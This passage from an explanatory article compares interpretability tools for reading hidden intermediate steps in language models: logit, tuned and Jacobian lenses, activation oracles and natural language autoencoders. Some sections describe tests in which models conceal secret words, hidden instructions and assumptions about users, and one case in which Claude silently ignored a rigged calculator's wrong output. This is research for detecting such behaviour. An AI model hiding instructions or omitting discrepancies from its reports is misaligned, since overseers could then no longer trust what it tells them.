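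This training target is poorly suited to finding intermediate variables. The model's output on the Dallas prompt is "Austin", so training counts it as an error if a tuned lens returns "Texas". If the activation holds both Texas and the fact that the text asks for a capital, the lens does best by returning "Austin", even if the model has not yet computed that answer. Gurnee and colleagues saw this on a prompt that leads from Mars to its colour. The tuned lens returned "red" from layer 38 of 100 onward, and "Mars" appeared only lower in its lists.

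They found a more basic problem in the first third of the layers, where A was nearly the identity matrix, so it barely changed the activation, and almost all of the tuned lens's advantage in prediction came from b. Because b is the same for every input, it carries no information about the activation, so a lens can get better at predicting the output without getting better at reading the activation.

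### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, starts from a question about cause and effect. If the activation pointed slightly more in some direction, what would the model become more likely to say? For a small change δ in h(ℓ, t), the final vector at position t′ changes by approximately

[∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)] δ

The bracket is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that gives the effect of each number in the earlier vector on each number in the later one. It differs from text to text. The J-lens averages it over positions t, over all positions t′ from t onward, and over 1,000 ordinary texts of 128 tokens each:

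J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

p = softmax(U norm(J(ℓ) h(ℓ, t)))

If J is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. For LLaMA-2 7B, J would have about 16.8 million entries per layer, and one only has to compute it once.

An example with invented numbers shows why the average tends to return the intermediate value rather than the answer. Let x be the amount of Texas in the activation, and let c be 1 if the surrounding text calls for a capital and 0 if not. Suppose the later layers add 2x to the score of "Texas" and 4xc to the score of "Austin". On the Dallas prompt, x and c are both 1, so "Austin" gets 4 and "Texas" gets 2. The derivative of the Austin score with respect to x is 4c. If one text in a hundred calls for a capital, that derivative averages 0.04, while the derivative of the Texas score is always 2. The J-lens therefore gives "Texas" a score of 2 and "Austin" a score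 of 0.04.

| Lens | What it does to h before the output step | Likely readout for the Dallas prompt in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | Nothing | "Texas" if the model stores it in output coordinates, otherwise fragments |
| Tuned | Applies a map trained to match the final output | "Austin" |
| Jacobian | Multiplies by the average derivative | "Texas" |

The Mars prompt produced much the same pattern. The J-lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens also returned "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

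Nanda explains the difference from the tuned lens in similar terms. A regression learns everything that tends to follow when an activation represents basketball, including the products of later computation. A tiny nudge towards basketball does not trigger that computation, so the derivative mostly reflects what the activation already contains. He also notes that much of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from including later positions. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Michael Jordan", but it may well appear later. In the paper's tests, versions of the J-lens restricted to a single position were only slightly better than the logit lens.

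Averaging has a cost, however. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them. They show that the strength with which J passes on a direction v is a product of three factors:

‖J v‖ = a(v) × ρ_lag(v) × ρ_context(v)

Here a is the average size of the effect, ρ_lag measures how steady the effect is across later positions, and ρ_context measures how similar it is across texts. Both ρ factors lie between 0 and 1. ρ_lag is higher for a document's topic, which has a steady effect, than for the grammatical type of the next word, which changes quickly. If a direction makes "Texas" more likely in half of all texts and equally less likely in the other half, ρ_context is 0 and the lens cannot show the direction, however much the model relies on it in each text. The lens could therefore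 miss an intermediate value that the model uses in only one narrow kind of calculation.

### Unstated steps in the readouts

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts with known intermediate values. The sets covered two-hop facts, arithmetic with an order of operations, questions in other languages, misspelled words, short passages that evoke an unnamed idea, and couplets in which the model has to plan a rhyme. A lens succeeded on a prompt if the intermediate value was among its top k tokens at any layer, and the researchers combined the results over many values of k.

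The J-lens came first on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-hop facts and evoked ideas, and substantial for the rest. The tuned lens came last, and it recovered almost nothing on evoked ideas and rhymes. In those two sets the researchers read the activation at a full stop or a line break, where the next token carries little information about the content.

Some of the most convincing readouts come from positions where the text is unrelated to the calculation. Researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the J-lens returned "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine" at later layers and "seven" later still. In the final layers it returned the rest of the word the model was copying. Across many such trials, the target value almost never appeared when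 the model wasn't told to think about it, so the lens was not picking up the value from the nearby text.

Step 3 of the argument, that the model computed the value, is harder to establish. J comes from the model's later layers, so it may carry associations that those layers would supply. When the researchers gave the model a list of animals, the J-lens already returned "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean" after the single word "shark". Similarly, it could return "Texas" as an associated word from an activation that holds only "Dallas". This is less of a problem for arithmetic, because J, unlike a probe, is not trained to add, and it is hard to see how loose association could produce 21, 42 and 49 in the order the calculation needs.

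### Depth, and what "workspace" means

Readouts are informative only in some layers. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens returned mostly noise up to about layer 38 of 100. Between about layers 38 and 92, its top words were often abstract and persisted from one position to the next. In the last few layers, they changed to the token the model was about to output.

The J-lens may produce noise in the early layers because there is nothing to read there or because it cannot read what is there. An experiment that did not use the lens suggests that the boundary between early and later layers is at least partly a property of the model. The researchers fed the model sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", with a blend of two countries' input vectors in the gap. As they changed the proportions of the blend, the activation in the early layers shifted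 gradually. From about layer 38, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

Gurnee and colleagues call the middle region the workspace, a term from global workspace theory in neuroscience. In that theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work separately, and a shared system selects one piece of information and broadcasts it to all of them (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). In a language model, a workspace is a small set of representations that the model can report, call up on instruction, reason with and pass on to many different operations, while most of its processing happens elsewhere. This definition concerns only function, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

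The J-space is an approximation of the workspace. Each token has a J-lens vector, the direction in the activation that raises that token's score. A point is in the J-space if it is a weighted sum of a few of these vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. The part of an activation that lies in the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the activation's variance. Dehaene and colleagues note that 25 concepts is far more than the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory, but many of the 25 are redundant. Later analyses found one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six across all layers. Dehaene and colleagues also stress that the brain's workspace depends on recurrent loops, which a transformer lacks within a forward pass.

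The model can use an intermediate value that never enters the workspace. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to continue a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, which requires some count of characters. Yet no numbers appeared in the J-lens readouts. When they asked for the length of a line in the same passage, numbers appeared at twenty positions and the model answered "46". An empty readout may therefore mean that the model processes the value automatically, outside the workspace.

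### Corrections: the R-lens and the J++ lens

A derivative describes small changes, but the J-lens multiplies it by the whole activation. This creates errors at every layer the calculation passes through, so the errors are largest for early layers. Suppose a layer multiplies two numbers, g and v. The derivative with respect to g is v, and the derivative with respect to v is g. Multiplying the first derivative by g and the second by v, then adding the results, gives 2gv, which is twice the true product. Normalisation causes the opposite error. Doubling a vector before normalising it doesn't change the result, so the derivative along the vector's own direction is zero and the signal vanishes.

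The R-lens changes the derivatives so that multiplying the derivative by the value gives the true output of each such part. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public release of fitted lenses, lists the three rules. The calculation treats the divisor in the normalisation and the nonlinear factor in the activation function as constants, and it halves the derivative wherever the model multiplies two branches together. The subject model's outputs stay the same.

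Tests on open-weight models measured how often an intermediate value was among a lens's top ten tokens, averaged over layers. The R-lens did no better than the J-lens on the smallest models but beat it on all the others, and its lead grew with model size, up to DeepSeek-V4-Flash with 284 billion parameters. On "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens returned "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens at layer 14. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. So at least some of the J-lens's noise in early layers came from the lens itself. Most of these concepts do appear in the J-lens's output at a later layer, so the R-lens is more useful for finding out when a value appears than whether it does.

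In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, announced a further correction called the J++ lens. The J-lens gives every position in its sample of texts equal weight, and some positions contribute very noisy derivatives. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters of similar ones, computes one Jacobian J(ℓ, k) for each cluster k, and combines them:

J⁺⁺(ℓ) = Σₖ wₖ J(ℓ, k)

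If each weight wₖ equaled the cluster's share of positions, this would be the ordinary average. The J++ lens instead learns the weights, and in practice this mostly discards the clusters that give bad readouts. It also uses the R-lens's modified derivatives and filters out spurious tokens afterwards. The result is still one matrix per layer.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens found intermediate variables more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens across their evaluations. They give no figures in their announcement and ask readers to treat the results like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting.

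### Two replications with different results

Nanda and two collaborators rebuilt the J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, using 25 texts instead of 1,000. They recovered intermediate values in the tests on other languages and on misspellings. The test on evoked ideas scored poorly, but Nanda counts it as a success because the data allowed only one correct word and related words ranked well above the others. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which he attributes to possible mistakes by the team or to a weaker model. On two-hop facts, the readouts looked reasonable at first, but replacing the answer in the activations had more effect than replacing the intermediate value. He suspects that pairs such as France and Paris were too closely related for the test to separate them.

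An independent experimenter got a much worse result for the J-lens on GPT-2. The experiment compared how highly the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own next token, using versions with 124 million and 355 million parameters. The J-lens ranked it lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger one, and the experimenter dismissed the one exception as a rounding error. The J-lens was also worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, and fitting it on five times as much text did not help.

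Most of the disagreement probably comes from what the two replications measured. Gurnee and colleagues found that in Claude, too, the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token. They regard this as a strength, because a lens that predicts the output tends to skip the steps before it. The GPT-2 experiment did not test for intermediate values. Its results for later tokens are harder to explain this way, because the J-lens averages over those tokens.

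The choice of model may account for part of that. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves little to correct. GPT-2 also produces extreme activations at the start of a text, which can distort an average. Leaving out the first 32 positions improved the J-lens's typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, though the logit lens was still far ahead. Small size alone does not seem to be the reason, because *The Jacobian lens*, a tutorial with its own tests, found that the J-lens beat the logit lens at recovering intermediate values in a model with 0.8 billion parameters. The margins meant little on the hardest sets, however, such as poetry, where the scores were 0.039 and 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Running the same tests for intermediate values on GPT-2 would show whether the two replications conflict.

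### What a word list leaves out

All three lenses converge on the next token in the last few layers, so a readout of "Austin" there shows only what the model is about to output.

At other depths, the lists contain words with no clear connection to the text. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether these were noise, concepts without a one-word name, or real content that they failed to recognise. Some words rank highly whatever the input. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) extended the J-lens to models that process images, where the same uninformative tokens topped the list for different pictures and the name of the object was further down. Huang and Wang corrected for this by subtracting the average activation over a set of ordinary photographs before applying the lens. A user who scans long lists at many layers and positions will also find some word that fits a theory,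 and Nanda expects many false positives. He recommends the J-lens more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

A lens can also return only single tokens. The J-lens returned "black" in a test where Claude considered blackmail, and "phot" where the intermediate value was photosynthesis. Numbers are a particular problem because many models split them into digits, so the intermediate value 7 in (3 + 4) × 2 has its own token, but an intermediate value of 22 does not.

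Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around this with a template lens. For each of about 12,700 words, they collected passages that lead up to the word, averaged the model's activations just before it, and used the average to find a direction for the word. On two-hop questions, the J-lens became much less accurate as the intermediate value grew from one token to four, while the template lens stayed about equally accurate. But someone has to choose the template lens's vocabulary in advance, and it sometimes gives the final answer instead of the intermediate value, as the tuned lens does.

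Even if a lens could read out longer words, its output would still be a list without grammar. If the readout for the Dallas prompt contains "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin", it doesn't show which is the starting point, which is the intermediate value and which is the answer. Similarly, "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a model that has worked out how many legs a spider has, or from one that holds three related ideas but has not yet connected them.

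## Verbalizers: language models that describe activations in sentences

A verbalizer returns sentences, which can express relations that a list of words leaves out. For example, it might return "The text asks for the capital of Texas, the state that contains Dallas". But a verbalizer is itself a language model with its own knowledge, so steps 2 and 3 of the argument are harder to establish for it than for simpler readers.

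### From untrained readers to trained ones

A language model turns each input token into a vector before its first layer, so a researcher can replace a token's vector with one from elsewhere. Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) and SelfIE (Chen et al., 2024) used this to read activations without any training. They replaced the vector of a token in a model's prompt with an activation, at the input or at an intermediate layer, and had the model describe the activation in words.

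Later that year, Pan and colleagues' LatentQA added training for the reader model. In the training data, an assistant is instructed to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate. The reader model receives activations from the conversation and learns to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The instructions determine the right answer, so nobody has to interpret the activations to label them.

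### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers of this kind on a wider range of tasks, in the hope that they would learn to answer any question about an activation. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the subject model. Its prompt gives the layer that the activations come from, then one placeholder token per activation, then a question. For three activations from layer 18, with "?" as the placeholder, the prompt might be:

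Layer 18: ? ? ? What is the sum of the numbers in the brackets?

At layer 1, the oracle has its own vector hᵢ at each placeholder. The researchers add the subject model's activation vᵢ to it:

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v. The formula rescales the activation to the length of the oracle's own vector, hᵢ, so if hᵢ has length 10, an activation of length 250 shrinks by a factor of 25. The oracle therefore receives the activation's direction but not its length. Karvonen and colleagues add the activation to hᵢ instead of replacing hᵢ with it because replacement made the oracle's vectors grow too large during training.

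The training mixture has about a million examples of three kinds. The first is the LatentQA data. The second consists of seven sets of yes/no questions about a text, such as whether it is positive in tone. In the third, the oracle receives activations from 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts up to 20 tokens just before or just after them. This task can use any text because it needs no labels. It also trains the oracle to recover nearby text, which makes text inversion (answering from the recovered text) a natural strategy. None of the three tasks directly requires the oracle to report an intermediate result of a calculation.

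Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on four tasks that involve uncovering information a model conceals. In the Taboo task, 20 versions of a Gemma model give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never say it. In the second task, a model responds as if the user were a particular gender but denies assuming one. In the third, called Secret Side Constraint, a Llama model follows an instruction without revealing it. The instruction is written in base64, a code that looks like random letters and digits. In the fourth, an auditor tries to identify the kind of harmful advice a model learned to give by using the difference between its activations and those of the original model.

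On Taboo, the oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. On Secret Side Constraint, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracle also did better on user gender. On the fourth task, it tied with a method that requires tuning for each model. Both scored 2 out of 5, which means they identified the topic of the harmful advice. The paper's headline result, that oracles are the best method on three of the four tasks, includes this tie. The exception was Secret Side Constraint, where simply prompting the model could get it to reveal its secret, as Anthropic notes in its summary of the work.

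Three of these secrets come from the subject model's training and are not steps in a calculation. The decoded instruction in Secret Side Constraint is closer to an intermediate variable, because the model has to work it out from the prompt and use it without stating it. But the oracle for that task was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which may have recovered the coded text from the activations and decoded it itself. The 59% is therefore good evidence for step 2 but not for step 3.

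Another of their experiments makes this explanation much less likely. The researchers trained subject models on facts about 100 invented people, then took activations from the text "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for her favourite food. Neither the text nor the oracle's training contains the answer. The oracles for open-weight models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained ones, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Oracles can therefore report facts that come from the subject model, but in this test they were usually wrong. They also answer even when they have little evidence, because their training does not teach them to express uncertainty.

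### Reading several layers at once

A standard oracle receives activations from one layer at a time, while a multi-layer oracle receives activations at the same positions from several layers, with a separate block of placeholders for each. In early tests on Qwen3-4B, a six-layer oracle answered up to 76.4% of yes/no questions correctly on seven tasks that were new to it, over 11 percentage points more than the single-layer version. The gains were largest on simple properties, such as whether a text is in English. These properties may be clearest in early layers, which an oracle reading only the middle of the model would miss.

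Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, credit the idea to their co-author Niclas Luick and use it in an improved training recipe. On AObench, their test suite for oracles, moving from layer 18 to layer 22 of Qwen3-8B raised the score by 0.025, and reading layers 21 to 25 together raised it by 0.05. Better conversational training data raised it from 0.244 to 0.310, so the choice of layers was not the main bottleneck.

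Reading several layers should help an oracle with hidden calculations. The steps can appear at different depths, as they did in Claude Opus 4.5, so an oracle that reads one layer could miss some of them. But when an oracle reads several layers, its answer no longer shows which layer held the value.

### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles need training questions with known answers, but nobody knows the correct answers to questions about a model's hidden steps. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training two models together. The describer ("activation verbalizer" in the paper) receives an activation and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor is trained to rebuild the activation from those passages alone. Together, the two models form a natural language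 autoencoder (NLA).

The describer D is a full copy of the subject model, with the activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt. The reconstructor R is a copy that stops at the layer where the activation came from. Training minimises the average squared distance between the activation h and its reconstruction:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖², where z is a description that D writes for h

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale all activations to length 1. If the reconstructions also have length 1, the squared distance between a reconstruction and the original is 0 if they match perfectly and 4 if they point in opposite directions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the squared distance is 2 if they are at right angles.

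The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the describer needs reinforcement learning because its output is a sequence of sampled words, and the derivative of the error does not pass through them. For the open-weight models, the describer writes several descriptions of each activation, and each description receives the reward −‖h − R(z)‖². Training then makes descriptions like those with the highest rewards more likely.

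This training was unstable when the describer and reconstructor started as plain copies of the subject model, and the describer wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give both models a warm start by first training them on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude reads snippets of text and writes what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The describer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. During the later training, a penalty keeps the describer's writing close to the style it learned from the summaries.

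They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. The scale is the same as for R², with 1 for perfect reconstruction. The warm start typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### Why good reconstruction does not make every sentence true

In its plain-language account, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Anthropic says it considers an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, but a false explanation can also do this. Suppose the describer wrote "Oklahoma" whenever the activation held Texas, and "Texas" whenever it held Oklahoma. The reconstructor would learn to swap them back, and reconstruction would be perfect even though every such statement was false. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld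 (2026) point out more generally that a description can identify an activation while misdescribing what it does.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested something close to this on Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers had Claude write false statements for the warm start. For a text about Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. After reinforcement learning, 99.3% of the autoencoder's claims about the texts were still false, yet it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an autoencoder with a normal warm start. Even with the normal warm start, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

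The false descriptions still tended to quote the last word of the text correctly, and that word may have been enough to reconstruct much of the activation. An autoencoder whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each description, which concerns the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. These results show that an autoencoder can reach a high FVE with descriptions that are almost entirely false. They come from one small model and a fifth of the training documents that Anthropic used, so the rates may not apply to larger autoencoders.

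Training for reconstruction does constrain the content of descriptions to some extent. In another run, every warm-start description ended with a statement that Carthage must be destroyed. The describer dropped it completely within 100 training steps, because a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor. However, a false statement can survive training if it varies with the activation in a regular way.

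The objective also does not require a complete description. At an FVE of 0.7, the reconstruction is missing 30% of the variation, which could easily include the difference between a sum of 7 and a sum of 8.

### Looking for hidden steps in the descriptions

Two-hop questions were among the first cases the Anthropic team tried. Subhash Kantamneni, a lead author, wrote in an online discussion that the team used these questions to build confidence that the method was doing something reasonable, and he pointed to a result from an early autoencoder for Claude Haiku 3.5. Neuronpedia's demonstration *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lets anyone run Llama or Gemma on a two-hop question about an animal. Individual examples like these do not measure how often a description contains the bridge entity.

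Kantamneni also warned that autoencoders struggle with numbers, because numbers are the kind of specific detail they make up. This is a serious limitation for anyone looking for the 7 in (3 + 4) × 2, though the numbers can still be right. In one of the paper's case studies, Claude Opus 4.6 received an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions indicated that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate method that traces causes inside the model supported this.

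A larger test used about 900 problems from US middle-school and Hungarian high-school competitions. The researchers prompted Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B to answer immediately, with no written working. Each prompt included ten solved examples and stated the problem five times, which slightly improved the models' answers. The researchers applied an autoencoder to the activation at the last position before the answer to look for anything like an internal chain of thought. The describer received neither the problem nor the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 graded each description five times on points such as whether it gave the answer, a solution method and intermediate values.

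The results for Qwen were poor. Gemma and Llama each solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems, and their descriptions contained the following:

| Share of descriptions that… | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mention the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| single out that answer | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| at least hint at steps towards it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
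| look at all like a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

One of the best descriptions was for a problem that asks for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). It contained the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2, along with some wrong numbers. A more typical description was for a problem about 12 boys and 3 leaders who each need 3 bottles of water. It included the correct intermediate value, 15, but in the equation "15 × 4 = 15". For the number of diagonals of an octagon, the description had the right formula and the right answer, 20, but neither of the intermediate values. Gemma may have memorized the answer.

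The large gap between right and wrong answers has at least two possible explanations. Many of the problems the models got wrong were harder, so there may have been little hidden reasoning to find. Or the describer may have recovered only the rough topic and likely answer from the activation and made up steps to connect them, which is easier when the answer is correct. The researchers could not rule out this second explanation. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote imitation descriptions from the problem statements alone, the best of ten led to reconstructions as accurate as those from the real description, although a single imitation usually did not.

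They also measured how precisely the autoencoders track numbers. They used a problem in which someone buys as many cans of soup as possible for a dollar, and varied the price per can. For all three models, the average activation over these versions was closer to the true activation than the autoencoder's reconstruction was, so the reconstruction error was larger than the typical difference the price made. Gemma's reconstructions still reflected the price to some extent, so the descriptions carried some information about it.

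### Who did the calculation?

*Trying to use NLAs to find out how Qwen 2.5 7B does* examined step 3 more closely by applying an autoencoder at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B just before the model produced each digit of a product. For 7 × 24 = 168, the descriptions contained other multiplication problems, such as 9 × 12 = 108 before the digit 1 and 2 × 8 = 16 before the digit 6. In 90.5% of cases, the stated result of the other problem had the right digit in the right place, compared with 15% after shuffling.

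A linear probe on the same layer predicted the digit only 50.8% of the time, so the describer was probably doing some of the arithmetic itself. An Anthropic researcher replied to the experiment with evidence that supports this. Replacing the layer 20 activations with those from another problem rarely switched the model's answer to that problem's answer, but the effect rose sharply between layers 22 and 24. The model seems to have settled on the digit only after the layer the autoencoder read.

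However, when Qwen got a digit wrong, the description indicated the same wrong digit in 88 of 137 cases (64%) and the correct one only once, so the describer was not just recovering the numbers in the problem and solving it correctly. Either the activation already favoured the wrong digit, or the describer, which began as a copy of Qwen, continued the calculation and made the same mistake. These results cannot distinguish between the two explanations, and they concern digits of the answer, not intermediate values.

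Oracles can complete even more of a calculation themselves. In the competition-mathematics test, the researchers gave an oracle for Qwen3-8B the activations from the whole problem text and asked what the model was computing. The oracle wrote fluent solutions that led to the correct answer, seemingly just as often when Qwen3 itself got the problem badly wrong. Those solutions described how to solve the problem rather than what Qwen3 had done.

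More training does not necessarily reveal more of the hidden steps. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer mathematics problems immediately, then checked whether the descriptions mentioned a plausible technique for reaching its answer. Scores rose during the first 100 training steps and then declined over the next 400, while reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that the describer replaces information that matters less for reconstruction with information that matters more. Their measure accepts any plausible technique, so some of the techniques that disappeared from the descriptions may be ones the model never used.

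### How the three kinds of reader compare

| Reader | Needed in advance | What a readout can express | Common failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | A chosen variable and labelled activations | A value of that variable | Learns to calculate the value from other information |
| Lens | The model's output matrix and, for most lenses, a sample of text | A ranking of single tokens | Returns associated words or the upcoming output; misses values without their own token |
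| Oracle | Training questions with known answers, then a question for each readout | An answer in sentences | Guesses from the question, or reasons from recovered text |
| Autoencoder | A warm start and expensive training of two models | A description, with no question needed | Makes up details; omits what does not help reconstruction |

An oracle is the most convenient of these if a researcher already suspects that the model computes 3 + 4. It can answer "What is the sum?" without a new set of labelled examples, so Anthropic's researchers hope it can serve as a probe on demand. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the question can hint at the answer, so an autoencoder gives stronger evidence when it mentions Texas without being asked. They also found that simple rewordings of the question changed the scores of their own question-answering versions by about 10%.

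Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that oracles may be too expressive. A model's activations may encode several clues that a user is Irish without encoding that conclusion, and an oracle could infer it from the clues. A linear probe is much less able to do this, although, as we saw, it can still add two digits. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) accepts that the system reading the activations will do some of the reasoning. Its method first recovers a text from the activation and then answers questions from that text. A person can inspect the text, which can make errors easier to catch, but the answer cannot show that the subject model made the inference itself.

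The compute that verbalizers need also limits how they can be used. For each activation, a probe or a lens needs little more than a matrix multiplication, while an autoencoder writes about 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an autoencoder on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so a researcher has to choose which positions to examine and may miss the one that holds the intermediate value.

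When a lens produces no interpretable reading, it often returns fragments such as "vah", which at least let the user see that the reading failed. A verbalizer usually returns a fluent sentence whether or not the activation supports it, so the user cannot recognize an unsupported description by its wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions mainly for recurring themes and use them to form hypotheses, which they then test by other methods.

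## What a reader should do, and which questions test it

Researchers judge readers on questions whose intermediate values they already know. Correct answers alone are not enough, because a reader that returned "7" for every activation would be correct on (3 + 4) × 2.

### Six properties that a reader can fail to have

The table lists six properties worth asking of a reader, each with a test and an example of a failure.

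| Property | Test | How a reader might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Compare readouts with the right values on many questions | It returns "8" for 3 + 4 |
| Specific | Count how many values the readout leaves open | It returns "a number" |
| Silent when there is nothing to read | Use activations that cannot hold the value | It returns "7" at the "3", before the model has reached the 4 |
| General | Use a kind of variable that its training did not cover | After training on sums, it cannot name a state |
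| True of this run | Change the context so that the same words lead to a different value | It returns "Texas" whenever the text mentions Dallas |
| Cheap | Add up the cost of reading every position of interest | The user can afford to read only a few positions |

When we know the possible values, we can easily measure a readout's specificity by counting how many of them it leaves possible. Two nonzero digits have 17 possible sums. The readout "7" leaves one, "an odd number" leaves eight, and "the result of an addition" leaves all 17. The last readout is correct for every question but doesn't help us identify the sum.

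Most readers find it difficult to return nothing because they rank candidates. A probe's probabilities for the 17 sums always add up to 1, so one sum always comes first, and a lens always has a top ten. The filter in Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++ lens removes spurious tokens, but it still leaves a ranked list of words, whether or not any of them is an intermediate value. Such a reader can return nothing only if someone adds a threshold or a "none" option.

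The test also needs activations that certainly do not hold the value. One candidate is a network with random weights, which researchers already use as a control for probes. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), probing, feature attribution and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a similar result from 2009, when neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional situations in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons it made.

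A random network is a fairly easy test for a reader trained on a normal one, since its activations look nothing like the reader's training data. Ordinary text in the normal model is a harder test, but it is difficult to be sure that the value is absent. For example, if we ask how many brackets there are in "(3 + 4) × 2", the model may add the numbers anyway. Positions before the 4 are safer, because the model has not yet received both numbers.

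A reader can also describe the text correctly but be wrong about what the model is doing as it processes that text. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) presents a method that interprets a direction in the activations by generating texts that activate it strongly. The researchers tested it on 21 topics, using the activation at the end of a neutral sentence. In one version the prompt only mentioned the topic, and in the other it told the model to focus on it. The method named 12 topics (57.1%) after a mention and 5 (23.8%) after the instruction to focus. A reader that tracked what the model was concentrating on should have named more topics after the instruction to focus. The researchers suggest that their method may pick up whatever the prompt makes salient. With only 21 topics, the size of the gap is uncertain.

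Generality is the main reason to prefer a verbalizer to a probe. Bauer and colleagues trained activation oracles on several narrow tasks, and the oracles could match linear probes but never clearly beat them. Someone who already knows which variable to look for and has labelled examples may therefore do as well with a probe, using much less compute.

Readers differ in how much data they need to set up and how much compute they need to run. Each lens in the public release *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* needed only 25 texts to fit. Bauer and colleagues trained each of their experimental oracles on 50 million tokens. The compute needed to run a reader matters most for autoencoders, which generate about 500 tokens for every activation.

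### Where the properties conflict

A reader that never returns a value passes every test of silence but has no coverage, meaning that it returns nothing even when there is a value to read. Bauer and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in oracles built on Qwen models, which often answered "No" to yes/no questions regardless of what the activation held.

On the Taboo task, the oracle named the secret word 46.6% of the time. A more cautious version drew ten answers for each item and kept only the items where at least eight agreed. It was right on 94.3% of those items, but they made up only 19.4% of the total.

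The rule cut correct answers from 46.6% to about 18% of all items, and wrong answers from 53.4% to about 1%. It discarded about three in five correct answers to remove nearly all the wrong ones. An investigator who will act on a single readout would probably accept that loss. The rule would suit a monitor that passes its alarms to a second check poorly, because the monitor would miss most of what it should catch. The rule also takes ten times as much compute to run.

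Checking whether samples agree catches only errors that vary between samples. An oracle that recovers the word "Dallas" and supplies "Texas" from its own knowledge would do so in every sample, so the check would miss this error.

Asking a readout to be specific also conflicts with asking it to stay silent when it has no basis for an answer, because a vague readout is hard to prove wrong. When Bauer and colleagues replaced the conversational training data with questions that encouraged concrete answers, measured hallucination at first increased. They attribute this to the oracle's more specific claims, which gave the grader more to mark as false.

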